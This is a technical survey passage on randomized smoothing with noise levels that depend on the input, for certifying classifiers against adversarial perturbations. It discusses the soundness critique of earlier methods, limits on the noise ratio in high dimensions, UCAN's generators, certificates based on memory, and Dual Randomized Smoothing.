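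Such a small difference matters because the length of high-dimensional noise is so predictable. In 3,072 dimensions it varies by only 1.3% around its typical value, so one noisy copy is enough to tell whether the noise level was 0.5 or 0.45. A base classifier can therefore respond to the noise level itself, as the one in this example does. In two dimensions, by contrast, the lengths at the two levels overlap almost completely. A disc around x₀ that contains 0.0029% of the noise at σ = 0.5 contains 0.0036% at σ = 0.45, and the smoothed answer stays the same.

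The theory also predicts a ball. Súkeník and colleagues repeat the Neyman–Pearson argument for two Gaussians of different widths. If the second Gaussian is narrower, the ratio of its density to the first one's is highest at a central point and falls in every direction, so the worst-case classifier puts its wrong answers inside a ball. If the second Gaussian is wider, the wrong answers fill everything outside a ball.

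The counterexample assumes a rule that assigns σ = 0.5 to x₀ and σ = 0.45 to x₁. A perfect search restricted to these two levels would choose 0.5 for both points, because the radius is slightly larger there. But gradient ascent starting near σ = 0.475, where the radius is zero, could increase the radius by moving σ in either direction. If the gradient is estimated, the direction could depend on the random draws.

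### The critique of 2022 and the responses

In an appendix, Súkeník and colleagues review four earlier papers on input-dependent noise. They describe the results of three of them, by Alfarra and colleagues, Eiras and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues, as "not mathematically valid". They do not say this of the fourth paper, by Wang and colleagues, whose method divides the input space into regions and keeps the noise level constant within each. Their objections to that method concern the resources it requires and its practicality.

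A two-dimensional example shows that the search of Alfarra and colleagues can produce a false certificate. The base classifier returns class 1 within a distance of 1 from the origin and class 0 everywhere else. At the point (50, 0), more noise keeps increasing the radius for class 0, so the search raises σ for as long as it runs. At σ = 20, for example, the radius is about 77, so the certified region includes the origin. But if the search at the origin starts from σ = 0.25, where 99.97% of the noisy copies receive class 1, it lowers σ. The deployed classifier then returns class 1 at the origin, inside the region certified for class 0.

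Súkeník and colleagues concede that this example is somewhat extreme. In two dimensions, it works only if the two noise levels differ by a large factor. For images, they rely on a general limit on how much the noise levels at two points can differ before the proof fails. This limit is very strict in high dimensions, and they find it "hard to believe" that an unstable, random search would stay within it.

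The worst-case argument concerns labels, but the same worst cases apply to the searches, which average numerical class scores. This is because a classifier that outputs labels is a special case of one that outputs scores, always giving one class a score of 1 and the others 0.

They also suspect that the radii Chen and colleagues reported may use raw averages instead of lower confidence bounds. They say this would be a serious mistake, separate from the one about noise levels, but they had no code to check. Chen and colleagues had already withdrawn their paper by the time the critique appeared at a conference in 2022.

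Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge in a later version of their paper that the standard certificate does not cover their data-dependent classifier. Eiras and colleagues write that each fixed-noise classifier is robust but that certification of the overall classifier is "not necessarily sound", which they call a known issue. Both groups add a memory of previously certified regions that overrides later predictions, and present their results as those of the system with this memory.

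Alfarra and colleagues' certified accuracies hardly changed when they added the memory. At radius 0.25, both versions of their paper give 68.3% on CIFAR-10 and 64.2% on ImageNet. They report that the memory procedure found no overlap between the certified regions of any two test images, so it had no conflicts to resolve. The lack of overlap is weak evidence that the original certificates were true, because Súkeník and colleagues attribute it to the distance between the images in these test sets, and an attack would use a slightly altered copy of one image, not another test image.

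### An unproved radius may still be true

The critique shows that the original radii do not follow from the measurements, but not that anyone could have attacked the image classifiers. Súkeník and colleagues make a stronger claim, that a radius "surely is not a valid certified radius" if some point within it uses a quite different noise level. This is correct if "valid" means proved from p_A. But the deployed classifier might still return the same class at every point in the ball, since f is usually far from the worst case.

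To succeed, an attacker has to find a point within the claimed radius where σ(x) is different, and the smoothed answer at that point has to change with the noise level. The second condition is realistic, since one of Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 images lost its correct class above a noise level of about 0.6. But an attacker would have to raise the level that far from 0.25, the best value for that image.

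Much less is known about the first condition. Comparisons of the chosen noise levels usually involve different images. Alfarra and colleagues, for example, show one image for which the search lowers σ from 0.5 to 0.368 and another for which it raises σ from 0.25 to 0.423. These figures confirm that one level does not suit all images, but they don't show how σ changes when a single image changes slightly.

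The noise level chosen by the search could change a little or a lot between neighboring images. The search usually draws one noisy copy per step, so two runs on the same image can end at different levels. But its steps are short, and Súkeník and colleagues found an undocumented feature that makes it more regular for stable images. The implementation clips average scores to the range 0.02 to 0.98. If the top class scores above 0.98 on every copy the search draws, the estimated radius is 2.05σ. With the published step size of 0.0001, each step raises σ by about 0.0002, whatever the image. Two neighboring images of this kind would receive the same level after the same number of steps.

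For such images, the original certificate may well have been true of the deployed classifier. But a proof would have to cover every point within the radius, and the procedure is only applied at x₀. Without that proof, the claimed radius is no more guaranteed than the robustness of an empirical defense that nobody has broken yet.

### The argument for holding the noise at the clean input

Hong and colleagues take the opposite view in their 2025 paper on UCAN, the system with unequal noise. One of their methods, which they call "certification-wise" noise, chooses the noise separately for each image, and they devote a section to showing that the method is sound.

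They accept the objection that earlier work's guarantee may fail if a method certifies x with one noise distribution and then classifies x + δ with another, because smoothing requires the same smoothed classifier at both points. They add that ANCER and another method needed an extra component to restore the guarantee, which reduced performance.

They argue that their own method avoids the problem because its spreads σ(x) and offsets μ(x) depend only on the clean input x, so they stay the same for every potential perturbation during certification. The resulting region "conceptually ensures robustness" around x, and certification never adds noise to a perturbed input. They also argue that all randomized smoothing depends on the clean input in this way, because it estimates the class probabilities at x and computes the radius from them.

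They support this with a version of their general theorem in which the scaling and the offset are σ(x) and μ(x). The prediction stays the same for every δ with

‖δ/σ(x)‖_p ≤ R,

where the division is separate for each input value and R is again the radius for the unscaled noise at the measured class probabilities. The smoothed classifier in the proof adds the noise chosen for x to the perturbed input x + δ. The printed proof mistakenly scales the image along with the noise, but this is easy to correct. With σ(x) and μ(x) held fixed, the theorem then follows from the earlier rescaling argument.

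The theorem is true, but a deployed system cannot run the classifier it describes on an image that an attacker has altered. The classifier adds noise chosen for the original image x, and the system receives only the altered image z = x + δ. If the system had x, it could classify x directly and the attack would have no effect.

The prediction algorithm in the UCAN paper takes an input, gets the offsets and spreads from the noise generator, and counts the base classifier's predictions under the resulting noise. When the input is z, the certification-wise generator returns μ(z) and σ(z), because the algorithm doesn't recover x. The theorem covers a classifier that uses μ(x) and σ(x), so it doesn't cover this algorithm.

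UCAN's noise depends on the perturbation δ in the same way as the noise in earlier methods, although Hong and colleagues draw a contrast by describing the earlier noise as a function of both x and δ. Alfarra and colleagues and Eiras and colleagues also choose the noise from a single image and keep it fixed while they certify that image. In their methods and in UCAN, δ affects the noise only because the deployed classifier later applies the same rule to x + δ.

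In standard smoothing, only the certificate depends on the clean input x. The values of p_A and the radius vary with x, but the classifier uses the same procedure and noise level σ for every input. Someone who receives x + δ can therefore add noise at level σ and obtain the answer that the certificate guarantees, without knowing x, δ or the radius.

The theorem would apply, for example, to an access system that stored the noise parameters chosen for each member's reference photograph and looked them up by the identity a visitor claims. An altered photograph would then receive the same noise as the reference photograph, provided the attacker could not change the claimed identity. An ordinary image classifier cannot do this because it has no record linking each incoming image to a clean one.

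### Which of UCAN's generators depend on the input

UCAN generates noise in three ways, and the problem affects only one. The hand-made pattern and the one learned for a whole data set do not depend on the image, so an attacked image receives the same noise as the clean one. Hong and colleagues correctly note that neither raises a soundness concern.

The certification-wise generator uses one small convolutional network to map the image x to an offset μ(x) for each pixel, and a second to map x + μ(x) to a spread for each pixel. A bounded output function keeps both within a fixed range, but it does not limit how quickly they change with the image. An attacker could therefore aim a perturbation at the generator as well as at the classifier.

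The offsets can break the guarantee even if all the spreads are constant. In the earlier example, two classes meet at zero on a line, with A on the positive side and σ = 1. A generator might learn to move each input toward the center of its class, by +1 for positive inputs and −1 for negative ones. An input at 0.1 then has noisy copies centered at 1.1, so it receives A with a certified radius of 1.1. An input at −0.1 has copies centered at −1.1 and receives B, also with a radius of 1.1. The two inputs are only 0.2 apart, so each lies well inside the region certified for the other class.

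Without the offsets, both inputs would have a certified radius of 0.1, their true distance to the boundary. The generator has added 1 to each radius without moving the boundary. Such false gains can become larger as the generator recognizes the classes more accurately, because it makes each input look as if it were far inside its class.

The headline improvement of up to 182.6% was achieved with this generator. It comes from comparing standard smoothing with a collection of fixed-noise classifiers, one for each test image, so it does not measure the certified accuracy of the classifier that UCAN would deploy. The same holds for the per-image noise in the earlier paper by Hong and Hong.

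## How fast the noise level may change from point to point

A valid certificate for input-dependent noise must compare the deployed classifier's noise at x₀ with its noise at the attacked point. Súkeník and colleagues worked out this comparison for noise levels that vary continuously with the input. Their certificate is sound, but it requires σ(x) to change very slowly. For images, the permitted changes are so small that the classifier can hardly adapt its noise.

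### The worst case for two noise levels

Let σ₀ be the noise level at x₀ and σ₁ the level at x₁ = x₀ + δ. Around x₀, f returns class A with probability p_A. The worst-case classifier returns another class, B, where the density ratio is large. When σ₀ and σ₁ differ, this classifier's decision boundary is a sphere instead of a flat surface, because the squared terms in the logarithm of the ratio no longer cancel.

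For σ₁ < σ₀, class B fills a ball centered at

x₀ + δσ₀²/(σ₀² − σ₁²).

With σ₀ = 0.5 and σ₁ = 0.49, this center is about 25 times as far from x₀ as x₁ is. As σ₁ approaches σ₀, the center moves to infinity and the ball becomes the usual half-space. For σ₁ > σ₀, class B is everything outside a ball whose center lies on the opposite side of x₀, at x₀ − δσ₀²/(σ₁² − σ₀²).

The probability that a Gaussian vector falls in a ball has no simple formula, but it can be computed from the non-central chi-squared distribution. This is the distribution of the squared distance between a fixed point and a Gaussian vector with unit variance in each of its d dimensions. F(λ, t) denotes the probability that this squared distance is at most t, where λ is the squared distance from the fixed point to the Gaussian's mean.

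For σ₁ < σ₀, the test first finds the size q of the ball that uses up the allowed error at x₀:

F(σ₀²‖δ‖²/(σ₀² − σ₁²)², q) = 1 − p_A.

It then computes the probability of the same ball under the noise at x₁:

ξ = F(σ₁²‖δ‖²/(σ₀² − σ₁²)², qσ₀²/σ₁²).

If ξ is below one half, the prediction at x₁ is provably A. When σ₁ > σ₀, the same calculation applies to class A's ball, which has probability p_A at x₀.

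In high dimensions, a much simpler rule approximates this test closely. With R = σ₀Φ⁻¹(p_A) for the standard radius, x₁ passes if

‖δ‖² + 2d(σ₁ − σ₀)² < R².

On CIFAR-10, √(2d) is about 78, so changing the noise level by 0.01 counts as much as moving the input by 0.78. With σ₀ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.999, the standard radius is 1.55. Points with σ₁ = 0.49 pass only up to a distance of 1.33 from x₀, and points with σ₁ = 0.48 do not pass at any distance.

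### The limit on the ratio of the levels

Súkeník and colleagues prove that ξ never decreases as x₁ moves away from x₀. If it exceeds one half at distance zero, the test therefore fails at every distance. Their main theorem gives a condition under which this happens. With s = σ₁²/σ₀² < 1, no point with noise level σ₁ passes if

log s + 1 − s < 2 log(1 − p_A)/d.

The proof uses a ball around x₀ with squared radius dσ₁², which contains more than half of the narrower noise. By the Chernoff bound, a standard limit on the tails of a distribution, the ball contains at most a share (s·e^(1−s))^(d/2) of the wider noise. If this share is below 1 − p_A, a classifier can return B throughout the ball and still fit the measurement at x₀.

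The condition can also be written in terms of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Multiplying both sides by −d/2 turns the left side into the divergence between the two noise distributions when both are centered at x₀. The test fails once this divergence exceeds log(1/(1 − p_A)), which is 6.9 for p_A = 0.999.

A corollary gives a slightly weaker limit that is easier to compute. No point passes if

σ₁/σ₀ < √(1 − 2√(−log(1 − p_A)/d)).

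For a CIFAR-10 image with p_A = 0.999, −log(1 − p_A)/d is 6.91/3,072, or 0.00225, and its square root is 0.0474. The corollary gives a minimum ratio of √(1 − 2 × 0.0474), or about 0.951. The theorem gives 0.953.

The table lists the theorem's minimum ratios for three data sets. The last column gives the exact ratio at which ξ reaches one half at distance zero.

| p_A | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | CIFAR-10, exact |
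|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.946 | 0.973 | 0.997 | 0.984 |
| 0.99 | 0.924 | 0.961 | 0.995 | 0.970 |
| 0.999 | 0.908 | 0.953 | 0.994 | 0.961 |
| 0.99993 | 0.892 | 0.945 | 0.993 | 0.952 |

The theorem's bounds, which Súkeník and colleagues describe as very tight, are fairly close to the true limit, but the true limit is stricter. At p_A = 0.999, the noise level on CIFAR-10 may fall by at most 3.9%, rather than the theorem's 4.7%. Both figures are smaller in higher dimensions, but the relative gap between them does not narrow.

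These limits apply at distance zero, and the permitted range narrows as the distance grows. In the example with σ₀ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.999, certifying a radius of 1 requires every noise level at distance 1 to lie between about 0.485 and 0.515. A similar theorem covers σ₁ > σ₀, where the exact limit at distance zero is a rise of about 4%.

On ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, the noise level may fall by only 0.3% to 0.7%. The 3% steps in Chen and colleagues' search would exceed this limit, although Súkeník and colleagues note that the search also draws smaller steps at random, so it can produce closer levels. Estimating the runner-up's probability separately leaves the restriction in place, because that probability only replaces 1 − p_A in the bound.

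### Why the limit tightens with dimension

As in the counterexample in 3,072 dimensions, the cause is that the length of the noise is predictable. The squared length, divided by σ², has mean d and standard deviation √(2d), so almost all noise vectors have length close to σ√d. Each input dimension gives one more observation of the noise level, so a single noisy copy of a known image is enough to estimate σ with a relative error of about 1/√(2d).

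The worst-case classifier therefore returns B when the noise vector is unusually short for σ₀ but normal for σ₁. Suppose p_A = 0.99 and the noise level drops by 10% while the input stays the same. In two dimensions, the worst-case probability of B rises only from 1% to 1.2%. It reaches 17% in 100 dimensions and 99% in 1,000.

The approximate rule gives the limit at distance zero as

|σ₁ − σ₀|/σ₀ < Φ⁻¹(p_A)/√(2d).

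The right side is Φ⁻¹(p_A) times the relative error in estimating σ from one noisy copy. The standard certificate has the same form, because it allows the input to move by Φ⁻¹(p_A) standard deviations of the noise along the attack direction. Moving the input changes the noise distribution along only one direction, but changing σ changes it in all d dimensions.

The problem also arises without the Neyman–Pearson proof. Súkeník and colleagues extended Li and colleagues' earlier certificate, which uses the Rényi divergence, another measure of the difference between distributions. That divergence grows with the dimension even when x₀ = x₁, and the extended certificate soon gives no positive radius.

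The limit also does not depend on the noise being Gaussian. An appendix to *SmoothMix* (2021), a paper on training smoothed classifiers, proves a limit for any noise with finite kurtosis, a measure of how often extreme values occur. If two inputs use different noise scales, the worst-case probability of keeping the class at the second input is at most proportional to 1/d, however close the inputs are. The paper concludes that the noise scale has to be almost constant within the region to be certified.

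Noise whose length varies widely is harder to recognize. The length of the generalized Gaussian described earlier varies widely because its values in different dimensions are not independent. In the ImageNet setting, its squared length follows a scaled chi-squared distribution with only eight degrees of freedom. At p_A = 0.999 and distance zero, its noise level could fall to about a third of its original value before the worst case reached one half. But this figure doesn't account for any movement of the input, and the earlier results suggest that this noise has drawbacks.

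As images get larger, the relative difference allowed between the noise levels σ(x) of two typical images shrinks, even though the distance between them grows with √d. Súkeník and colleagues point out that distances to the decision boundary grow at the same rate, so σ must also grow with √d to certify comparable changes. The permitted rate of change then falls as 1/d. Over a distance proportional to √d, the relative difference therefore shrinks as 1/√d.

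### A certificate for slowly varying noise

The two-level test checks one point at a time, but a certificate has to cover every point within a radius. Súkeník and colleagues reduce this to two checks per distance by proving that if a point fails the test at some noise level, it also fails at any level further from σ₀ on the same side.

For lower noise levels, the proof relies on the ball being convex. If the ball for class B holds more than half of the noise around x₁, it must contain x₁. Narrowing the noise pulls every noisy copy straight toward x₁, so copies inside the ball stay inside and the ball's probability cannot fall. The arrangement that most favors class B under the narrower noise is therefore at least as bad for class A. So at each distance, testing the lowest and highest noise levels that any point there could have is enough.

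To bound these two levels, the method requires a limit on the semi-elasticity of σ(x), the largest rate at which its logarithm changes with distance. If this rate is at most r, then every point at distance a from x₀ has a noise level between

σ₀e^(−ra) and σ₀e^(ra).

The certified radius is the largest distance at which both extremes pass. A program finds it by trying increasing distances until one fails. Sampling at x₀ is the same as in standard smoothing, so p_A is still the only quantity measured.

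This radius cannot exceed the standard radius for the same σ₀ and p_A. For any point x₁ beyond the standard radius, there is a half-space classifier that matches the measured p_A and has x₁ on the wrong side of its boundary. More than half of any isotropic noise around x₁ then falls on the wrong side, whatever the noise level. Varying the noise level can therefore help only by giving some inputs a better σ₀.

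The approximate rule shows how much the certificate loses in return. For small r, it gives a radius of about

R/√(1 + 2dσ₀²r²).

The table lists the resulting losses for CIFAR-10.

| Noise level σ₀ | Cap with constant noise | Loss at r = 0.01 | Loss at r = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 1.9% | 7% |
| 0.50 | 1.91 | 7% | 22% |

A varying σ(x) reduces certified radii less at low noise, where the radii are shorter and σ(x) therefore has less distance over which to change. On ImageNet with σ₀ = 0.5, r = 0.01 would reduce the radius by about 70%. Keeping the loss at 7% would require r to be about 0.00125.

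### Noise levels from nearest neighbors

The method needs a function σ(x) that changes slowly and is larger for inputs far from the decision boundary. Súkeník and colleagues propose

σ(x) = σ_b · exp(r(D(x) − m)),

where D(x) is the average distance from x to its k nearest training images. The constant σ_b sets the base level, and m shifts the exponent so that σ(x) is close to σ_b for the images with the smallest D(x). In the experiments, k is 20, and m is 5 on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 on MNIST.

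By the triangle inequality, moving x changes its distance to any fixed image by at most the distance moved. The same bound holds for the average distance to the k nearest images, even when the set of nearest neighbors changes, so the semi-elasticity of σ(x) is at most r. Because σ(x) is deterministic and depends only on x and the training set, the certificates hold for the deployed classifier without storing earlier inputs.

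It is less clear whether the function assigns suitable noise levels. It is based on the idea that dense clusters of training images tend to lie near the decision boundary, while isolated images lie further away. Súkeník and colleagues acknowledge that Euclidean distance between images may not reflect differences in their content, and that the function may therefore fit image data poorly.

They compared it with constant noise at σ = 0.12, 0.25 and 0.50, setting σ_b to the same values and using r = 0.01 and 0.02. Certified accuracy improved at the two lower levels and generally fell at 0.50. The sudden drop at the cap became milder, because the cap is a multiple of σ(x) and so differs between images.

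The losses in the previous table explain this pattern. On CIFAR-10 with r = 0.01, σ(x) is on average about 5% larger than σ_b. At 0.12 and 0.25, the larger noise raises the cap by more than the loss from varying the level. At 0.50, the 7% loss exceeds the gain.

But standard smoothing can also use a 5% larger σ. Súkeník and colleagues then raised the constant level to the average of σ(x), which is 0.126, 0.263 and 0.53 on CIFAR-10. Input-dependent noise did not improve certified accuracy over this baseline at any level, on either data set. The gains at small σ therefore came from using more noise on average. Súkeník and colleagues still consider the milder drop at the cap an advantage.

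Clean accuracy did not change significantly either. The table gives CIFAR-10 averages over eight runs with r = 0.01. The spread is the standard deviation of accuracy between classes, in percentage points.

| Base level | Noise | Accuracy (%) | Spread between classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | Input-dependent | 85.2 | 7.6 |
| 0.12 | Constant at base level | 85.1 | 7.6 |
| 0.12 | Constant at average level | 85.3 | 7.6 |
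| 0.25 | Input-dependent | 78.0 | 9.9 |
| 0.25 | Constant at base level | 79.2 | 9.7 |
| 0.25 | Constant at average level | 78.0 | 10.1 |
| 0.50 | Input-dependent | 67.3 | 12.0 |
| 0.50 | Constant at base level | 67.4 | 12.2 |
| 0.50 | Constant at average level | 67.3 | 12.3 |

The largest difference, 1.2 points at 0.25, is within the variation between training runs. On MNIST, accuracy stayed at about 99% under all three kinds of noise. So this σ(x) did not resolve the trade-off between accuracy and radius or treat the classes more evenly. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* also finds no notable improvement over constant noise.

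Training with the same function did not reliably help. Increasing the rate at which the training noise varies between images from 0.01 to 0.04 raised certified accuracy at large radii but reduced clean accuracy. At a rate of 0.01 on CIFAR-10, training with constant noise at the average level worked better for σ_b = 0.12 and about equally well for σ_b = 0.25. For σ_b = 0.50, results varied too much between training runs to tell which method was better.

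The method did better on artificial data built to suit it, where one class fills a narrow cone and points are denser near its tip. In two dimensions, with r = 0.2, accuracy rose from 94.3% to 96%, and certified radii improved too. In 180 dimensions, r had to be reduced to 0.01, and accuracy rose from 71.3% to 72.6%. In 400 dimensions, with r = 0.005, accuracy was 62.3% with either kind of noise. A σ(x) that better matches the data can therefore improve results, but the possible improvement shrinks as the dimension grows.

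### Numerical failure on ImageNet

The certificate adds little computing time on CIFAR-10, taking 15 to 20 seconds per image instead of 15. However, the non-central chi-squared distribution is hard to evaluate when the two noise levels are almost equal, because the centers of the balls are then very far away and the function's inputs become very large. With σ₀ = 0.5 and r = 0.01, the non-centrality parameter λ is about 10,000. It rises to about 170,000 at σ₀ = 0.12 with the same r, and would be about four million for σ₀ = 0.25 and r = 0.001.

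Súkeník and colleagues avoid some of these cases by testing a noise level slightly further from σ₀ than necessary. This keeps the certificate sound, because a more distant level can only be harder to pass, but it reduces the radius. They also have to tune the substitute levels for each input dimension and p_A. Even with this workaround, the calculation is too unstable for ImageNet.

The obstacle is computational, and a more stable method could remove it. The approximate rule above avoids the chi-squared distribution, but a certificate based on it would need a proven bound on the approximation error. ImageNet would still require the very small values of r given earlier.

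### What the bound leaves open

The limit on the noise ratio applies to certificates that use only p_A at x₀ and must hold for every base classifier. It does not show that a particular network's prediction changes when σ changes by 5%. A measurement that rules out the worst-case classifier could relax this limit, as it could the dimension limit of Kumar and colleagues.

One such measurement is the top-class probability at x₀ under other noise levels. If f still returns A on most noisy copies of x₀ at σ = 0.45, then f is not a classifier that switches to B at that level. The standard certificate for the fixed level 0.45 then covers every nearby point that uses this level. Certifying x₀ at each level that σ(x) can take within the radius, and keeping the smallest result, would give a sound guarantee without requiring σ(x) to change slowly. But the lowest level would limit the radius, so this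 would help little if σ(x) varied strongly near x₀. Each level would also need its own sample and a share of the failure probability.

Ettedgui and colleagues give a general reason to separate smoothing from gathering information. When the same noise is used for both, increasing it reveals more about the decision boundary but lowers accuracy. Their analysis keeps the smoothing noise fixed but allows the information to come from other distributions.

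*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* assumes, for constant σ, that the base classifier's scores change slowly. The same assumption would help less than one might expect when σ varies. On CIFAR-10, lowering σ from 0.50 to 0.48 shortens a typical noise vector by about 1.1, and a score that changes by at most 1 per unit of distance can still fall from 1 to 0 over that length. To rule out the worst case this way, the scores would have to change even more slowly, and few ordinary networks meet such a limit.

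The classifier can also adapt to a noisy view of the input instead of the input itself. *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh et al., 2024) divides the classification into several noisy steps, each of which can use the results of earlier ones. For example, the first step can use a noisy version of an image to compute a mask that selects the parts the next step examines. The paper bounds how much a perturbation can affect all the steps together using differential privacy, originally a theory of how much a published result reveals about any one person's data.

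The noise levels of the steps are fixed in advance, so the bound on σ₁/σ₀ does not apply. For L∞ perturbations on ImageNet, Lyu and colleagues report certified accuracy up to 1.6 percentage points higher than with standard smoothing. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) uses privacy filters, which let each step's guarantee depend on earlier results as long as the total stays below a preset limit.

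*Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2023) combines several smoothed classifiers with different fixed noise levels and uses their abstentions to decide which one's prediction to use. The effective noise level therefore varies between inputs, although each component is still an ordinary smoothed classifier. Sun and colleagues use a single smoothed classifier whose noise level can vary but must be constant within each certified region.

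## Holding the noise level constant around each input

On images, a noise level that varies continuously with the input can change only very slightly before the certificate fails. If the noise level is instead constant inside each certified ball, it can differ by any amount between balls.

Suppose σ(x) equals σ(x₀) at every point within distance R_σ of x₀, and let R_c = σ(x₀)Φ⁻¹(p_A) be the standard radius. The deployed classifier h(x) = g(x, σ(x)) then provably returns the same class at every point closer to x₀ than

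min(R_σ, R_c).

Sun and colleagues state this as a theorem, but it follows from the standard certificate in one line. For any such point x,

h(x) = g(x, σ(x)) = g(x, σ(x₀)) = g(x₀, σ(x₀)) = h(x₀).

The second equality holds because x lies within R_σ of x₀, and the third because x lies within R_c. The methods that search for the best noise at each input had no proof of the second equality.

The argument also holds if R_c comes from another certificate, such as the one based on the gradient. It covers other settings that a method adapts to each input, including the shape of the noise, an offset or a score function. The difficulty is finding a rule that adapts the setting to the input but provably gives the same result at every nearby point.

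A simple rule could reuse D(x), the average distance to the nearest training images, which changes by at most the distance that x moves. For example, it could set σ = 0.5 wherever D(x) is above 10 and σ = 0.25 everywhere else. For an image with D(x) = 11.5, the noise level stays at 0.5 within a distance of 1.5, so R_σ is 1.5 and can be computed without sampling. As with the continuous version, it is doubtful that such a rule would assign useful noise levels.

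### Why the limit on varying noise does not apply

Súkeník and colleagues proved their limit for two points with different noise levels. They also note that when the levels are equal, as they are inside the ball of radius R_σ, the worst-case classifier is the half-space of Cohen and colleagues. The certificate does not cover points outside the ball.

Sun and colleagues explain it differently, writing that proofs based on the Neyman–Pearson lemma cannot allow a reasonably flexible σ(x) and that they avoid this problem by using Lipschitz continuity. Here, that means the limit on the slope of Φ⁻¹(p_A) from the standard certificate. Their proof divides the input space into sets on which σ is constant and applies this limit within each set.

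The limit on the slope of σΦ⁻¹(p) and the Neyman–Pearson lemma give the same radius when σ is constant, and both fail when σ changes. In the earlier 3,072-dimensional counterexample, σΦ⁻¹(p) for class A drops from 2.01 to −1.91 between two points 0.001 apart, because σ falls from 0.5 to 0.45. All of the flexibility therefore comes from holding σ constant locally. On CIFAR-10, the Neyman–Pearson test would give the same minimum of R_σ and R_c for noise levels of 0.25 and 0.5, since no point beyond the switch could pass it.

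### Storing the regions of earlier inputs

One way to hold the noise level constant is to reuse earlier choices. According to Sun and colleagues, Wang and colleagues' 2021 method builds a collection of balls during testing and assigns one noise level to each. An input that falls into an existing ball takes that ball's level.

In the later version of their paper, Alfarra and colleagues store each input with its predicted class and certified region, but not its noise level. For every new input, the system chooses a noise level, computes a prediction and a region, and compares them with everything in memory:

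- If the new region overlaps a stored region with the same class, the system adds the new input unchanged.
- If the new input lies inside a stored region with a different class, the system returns the stored class instead of its own prediction. It also cuts the new region down to the part inside the stored one.
- If the new input lies outside a stored region with a different class but the two regions overlap, the system keeps its prediction and shrinks the new region until they no longer overlap.

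Later inputs inside a stored region therefore always receive the stored class, so the certificate is sound by construction and no longer depends on the base classifier. For example, a system could guess the class of its first CIFAR-10 image and certify a radius of 56. That certificate would also be sound, because the ball contains every valid image and all later images would receive the same class. The standard radius only keeps the stored regions small enough that the system rarely has to override a prediction.

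The answers also depend on the order of the queries. In the counterexample, x₀ and its close neighbor x₁ both receive label A if x₀ arrives first, and both receive label B if x₁ does. Two servers with different query histories can therefore classify the same image differently. To stay consistent, they would have to share one memory and process overlapping queries in sequence. Sun and colleagues object to stored regions for these reasons.

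The order matters most when the altered image comes first, as it normally does in an attack, because the system has usually never seen the clean original. The memory then contains no region around the original, so the system chooses a new noise level for the altered image, and its answer need not match the one the original would have received. If the original arrives later, it may inherit the wrong class. An attacker could also submit images to claim regions that other users' images will fall into.

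The system also needs more memory as it is used. At one byte per value, a million ImageNet inputs take up about 150 gigabytes, and the system has to compare each new input with all of them.

### Certifying the choice of noise level

Dual Randomized Smoothing, the method of Sun and colleagues, needs no memory. It chooses σ with a second smoothed classifier, called the variance estimator, whose classes are a few fixed noise levels, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0.

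For an input x, the procedure first adds noise at a fixed level σ_e to many copies of x, and the estimator picks a level for each copy. The most common choice becomes σ(x). Since this is ordinary smoothing with constant noise, the standard certificate gives a radius within which the choice stays the same:

R_σ = σ_eΦ⁻¹(q),

where q is the share of noisy copies that receive the chosen level (in practice, a lower confidence bound on it). The procedure then smooths the image classifier with σ(x), computes R_c as usual and reports the smaller of the two radii.

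Suppose σ_e = 1 and the estimator picks 0.5 on 80% of the copies, so R_σ is 0.84. If the image classifier returns the top class on 99% of copies at σ = 0.5, R_c is 1.16. The certified radius is the smaller of the two, 0.84. To certify the full 1.16, the estimator would have to pick 0.5 on about 88% of the copies.

Sun and colleagues set σ_e at least as high as the largest level on the list, because the sampling cap on R_σ would otherwise limit the final radius. The estimator therefore always receives very noisy images, even when it should choose a low noise level.

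Each certificate can fail because of sampling error. If the two fail with probabilities of at most α and β, the combined guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − α − β by the union bound, which doesn't require the failures to be independent. The procedure allows each certificate a failure probability of 0.0005 to keep the total failure probability at most 0.001.

The split lowers R_c only slightly. With σ = 1, 100,000 samples and the top class on 80% of them, R_c falls from 0.8277 to 0.8267. With the top class on 99% of them, R_c falls from 2.2900 to 2.2877. With the 10,000 samples used in the main experiments, the cap falls from about 3.20σ to 3.17σ. Sun and colleagues also checked their proofs by computer in Lean, a language for formal mathematics.

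### What the estimator learns

The training labels come from a search like the ones described earlier. For each training image, Sun and colleagues compute an approximate radius at every noise level on the list, using only 100 noisy copies. The search doesn't need to be sound because the certificate doesn't depend on the labels.

The training uses soft labels, in which each noise level gets a weight proportional to the exponential of its radius. The simplest label, the level with the largest radius, would not reflect how much radius is lost by choosing the wrong level. If the radii at the three levels are 0, 1.6 and 0, a wrong choice reduces the radius from 1.6 to 0, and the middle level gets a weight of 71%. If the radii are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, a wrong choice reduces the radius by only 0.1, and the middle level gets a weight of 36%.

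The estimator's training gives more weight to images whose best noise level is rare. It also includes a consistency term that encourages the estimator to pick the same level for different noisy copies of an image, which increases R_σ. This term lowers results slightly at small radii and raises them at large ones. Sun and colleagues found that soft labels make the estimator choose the best level less often but also reduce the number of large losses. After training the estimator, they fine-tune the image classifier on noise at the levels the estimator chooses.

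Computing the labels takes the most GPU time. On ImageNet it took 128 GPUs about 42 hours, or 5,400 GPU-hours, compared with six GPU-hours on CIFAR-10. Training on 20% of the CIFAR-10 images hardly changed the results, which suggests that the procedure could use less GPU time.

Certifying a CIFAR-10 image with 10,000 samples took 22.6 seconds, about 60% longer than the 14.1 seconds for standard smoothing. Both stages draw the full number of samples, but the estimator is a much smaller network than the image classifier, which probably explains why the time doesn't double.

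### Small radii near a switch

Any rule that uses more than one noise level must switch between them somewhere, and R_σ shrinks to zero as the input approaches a switching point. If the estimator picks a noise level of 0.5 on 52% of the noisy copies and 1.0 on the rest, R_σ is only 0.05, however stable the image's class is. If no level clearly reaches a majority, the procedure abstains.

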